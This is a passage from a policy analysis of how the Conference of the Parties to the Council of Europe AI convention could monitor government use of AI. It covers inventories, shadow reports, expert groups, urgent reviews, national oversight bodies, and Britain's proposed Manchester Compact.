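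An inventory creates a record where there may have been none. If a journalist later finds a system that the government left out, the government has to explain a false report, even if nobody has proved that it misused the system. The Dutch and British registers show that governments can run inventories, but that officials leave out most systems unless somebody checks.

At two hours each, listing the 433 systems that Dutch auditors counted would take 866 hours, or about half a year's work for one official. The template could also include a question about which bans the government considered under Article 16. The answers would show which uses of AI governments had decided to ban, but they would not create the red lines that Global Partners Digital wanted.

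### Publication and a deadline for submissions

The rules could require the secretariat to publish each report on receipt, as it does for the minorities convention, and give outsiders three months to respond. The government could then have a month to answer, so the Conference would have both accounts within four months. This would mainly help people report evidence they already have. It would cost little beyond translation and some staff time.

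The rules should allow any organisation to make submissions without accreditation. According to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026), CDNET admitted 34 organisations as observers in April, but Türkiye objected to the International Network Against Cyber Hate. The committee accepted the objection and closed the matter. The Netherlands had it reopened the next day, but members could not agree whether to refer it to the Committee of Ministers and postponed the decision until June. If organisations needed this kind of accreditation to submit shadow reports, one government could delay a critic's report for months.

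### A standing expert group

A group of lawyers and engineers, set up under Article 23(6), could compare each inventory with the risk assessments and shadow reports, question the government and publish its findings. The group would strengthen assessment more than detection, although its engineers might notice that a system needs data missing from its inventory entry.

The Council of Europe's *Ukraine* (2026) reports that GREVIO, the expert group on violence against women, published its first evaluation of Ukraine in September 2026, during the war. Such groups can evidently work in difficult conditions. But GREVIO and the minorities committee have explicit mandates in their treaties, and a government could argue that "expertise" in Article 23(6) means advice, not the examination of countries. The experts could avoid this objection by advising the Conference, which would adopt the findings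 in its own name, but governments could then soften them.

CDNET gives a rough idea of the cost. Its 47 members meet twice a year for three days, or 282 member-days a year. A ten-member expert group on the same schedule would need 60, and a five-day visit by three of them would add 15, for a total of 75, about a quarter of CDNET's. Engineers' fees and secretariat staff would add to the cost.

### An urgent procedure between reports

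The rules could let a third of the parties, or the expert group, request a special report when a government announces a measure that may seriously damage democratic institutions. GRECO adopted a report on Poland's judicial laws fifteen weeks after invoking its urgent rule, whereas the expected delay under a five-year cycle is about four years. The procedure would be most useful for published laws, such as one that gave court functions to AI, and would help with secret surveillance only after a leak.

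The Conference also has to be able to meet. A passage in the explanatory report implies that only a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers can call a meeting, but the treaty also lets the Secretary General call one. The treaty should prevail over the report, and the rules could settle the point by allowing urgent reviews in writing. The main drawback is that urgent reviews would require work at short notice. Governments might also use the procedure to embarrass rivals, which is a reason to require more than one government to start it.

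### Direct reports from national oversight bodies

The bodies that each party must designate under Article 26 could write directly to the Conference instead of going through the foreign ministry. This option could reveal the most about records inside ministries, because some of these bodies can legally demand files. The Dutch data protection authority relied on this power to establish the unlawful use of nationality in the childcare benefits case.

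ENNHRI and Equinet (2023), the European networks of human rights institutions and equality bodies, pointed out during the negotiations that their members already handle complaints about AI and work with governments to map its use by public authorities. Both networks are now CDNET observers. State auditors are another possible source of information. Audit offices in several European countries have examined AI in EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026).

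The quality of these reports would depend on how independent the national bodies are. The treaty allows oversight units inside government, and Hungary's data protection authority found nothing unlawful in the use of Pegasus. States were also slow to prepare. Hersey (2024) reports in *First legally binding international AI convention faces uphill struggle as hype cools* that none had submitted plans for an oversight body by August 2024. The Conference would pay almost nothing for the reports, while the national bodies would need staff and the legal powers that the Assembly tried to write into the treaty.

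### Reviewing a country that has not reported

Unless the parties adopt a rule to prevent it, a government could avoid review by not submitting a report. The Conference could set a date for discussing each country and keep to it even if no report arrives, relying on shadow reports, oversight bodies and published laws. UN committees can already consider countries that have not reported. Outsiders with evidence would no longer have to wait for the government's report, and some governments might report so that the Conference doesn't hear only from their critics.

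The review would take about as long as an ordinary one but would have less evidence to draw on, and the government could dismiss the result as one-sided. The Conference should therefore limit its findings to what documents or several independent sources confirm. If a country has closed its independent organisations, the Conference might be able to say little more than that the report was missing.

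### Objections to stronger rules

Article 23(4) requires consensus only for the rules of procedure themselves. With five parties, any one of them can block those rules, but the parties could agree on a short text that lets a larger majority adopt the template and other details later.

The EU wants 27 votes, which makes it harder for the parties to agree on rules. If the parties were the EU and four states, the EU would hold 27 of 31 votes and could pass any decision alone, even under a two-thirds rule. The other four would have good reason to insist on consensus, or on a rule that counts parties instead of votes. The EU will also need time to agree on its position. Under the Commission's proposal for ratification, which EU Monitor reproduces, the member states' ministers must adopt the EU's position on the rules before the Conference adopts them.

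If one party still refuses, the others can voluntarily publish inventories and invite reviewers. That would produce useful examples, though mostly from governments with few problems to hide.

GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a think-tank study, argues that the convention's value will depend on ratifications beyond Europe. Strict monitoring might deter Canada, Japan or the United States from joining, and a party that dislikes the rules can leave with about three months' notice. However, the United States and Kazakhstan already accept review by other governments as members of GRECO. The Conference could set a minimum level of monitoring for all parties and let willing ones accept visits and expert findings as well.

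European governments that want to avoid scrutiny could also choose a common minimum. A small treaty with real reviews would probably do more for democracy than a large one that only collects reports. But a treaty limited to Europe would cover countries that are already subject to the European Court of Human Rights.

Small states, including the signatories Andorra, Liechtenstein and San Marino, lack staff, and many already struggle with UN reports. A microstate's inventory would be short, however, because it would have few systems to list. The Conference could also ask for a full report only every four or five years, with short updates in between, and accept documents that governments have written for other purposes. HUDERIA's documentation templates are due by the end of 2027, although CDNET postponed its discussion of them in April.

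The objection that publication would help criminals and hostile states is fair for details of how a police system works, but weaker for the agency's name and the system's purpose. Parties could give the technical details only to the national oversight body, much as the EU's AI Act keeps some police entries in a closed section. Intelligence systems are harder to cover because no rule of procedure can override the national security exemption. The EU has also asked the Commission not to discuss such activities, so even the question about the number of withheld systems might fail.

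Other bodies already do this work. The Venice Commission assesses laws, GRECO reviews courts, and the Council of Europe has a data protection committee. The Council is also looking for overlaps. CDNET has to take stock of what the other committees do on AI, and according to the Council's *Meeting Report* (2025), internal evaluators are assessing whether the organisation's AI work adds value. The Council says this evaluation covers the convention and will guide future work. New procedures would be easier to defend if the Conference referred laws to the Venice Commission and kept the inventory for itself, since none of these bodies collects it.

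This objection is stronger for the EU, because the AI Act already has its own authorities and database. Under Article 3 of the proposed decision on EU Monitor, the EU would implement the convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other EU law. But Article 27 of the convention lets EU states apply EU rules among themselves only if this doesn't affect the treaty's full application towards other parties. The EU must therefore still report to the Conference. It could save work by attaching its AI Act records, but these would not show whether a government was using a lawful system against its opponents.

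### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Companies hold much of the evidence about covert political messages, and the treaty gives the Conference no direct power over them. A British proposal might help. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on 30 November 2026 for an international agreement on AI, which Britain wants to conclude as the "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20.

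Two of the four proposed principles concern monitoring. Developers would have to disclose the risks they know of and report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check how developers manage those risks. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the experts could be "potentially embedded within the AI labs", according to a transcript that the MP Liam Byrne published (*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). Burnham described the principles as the start of a conversation. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

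Mandatory disclosure would leave companies less choice about what to reveal. It would matter for democratic erosion only if the definition of "incident" included political misuse by customers. Burnham was mainly concerned about AI that improves itself beyond human control, and experts who look for that danger might never examine an account that writes comments for a ruling party. Disclosure can also be incomplete. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about its safety work.

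A G20 agreement would normally be a political commitment with no parties, no duty to report and no Conference to follow it up. The only G20 members that have signed the AI convention are Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. China, also a G20 member, would have to agree to disclosures that might expose influence operations like those OpenAI has linked to Chinese law enforcement.

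The two instruments could still support each other. The Conference's reporting template could ask governments to include incidents that AI companies disclosed to them, since the parties must already report on private-sector risks. If a company suspected a government of misusing its model, other governments would then learn of the incident, provided the company had told someone other than the government it suspected.
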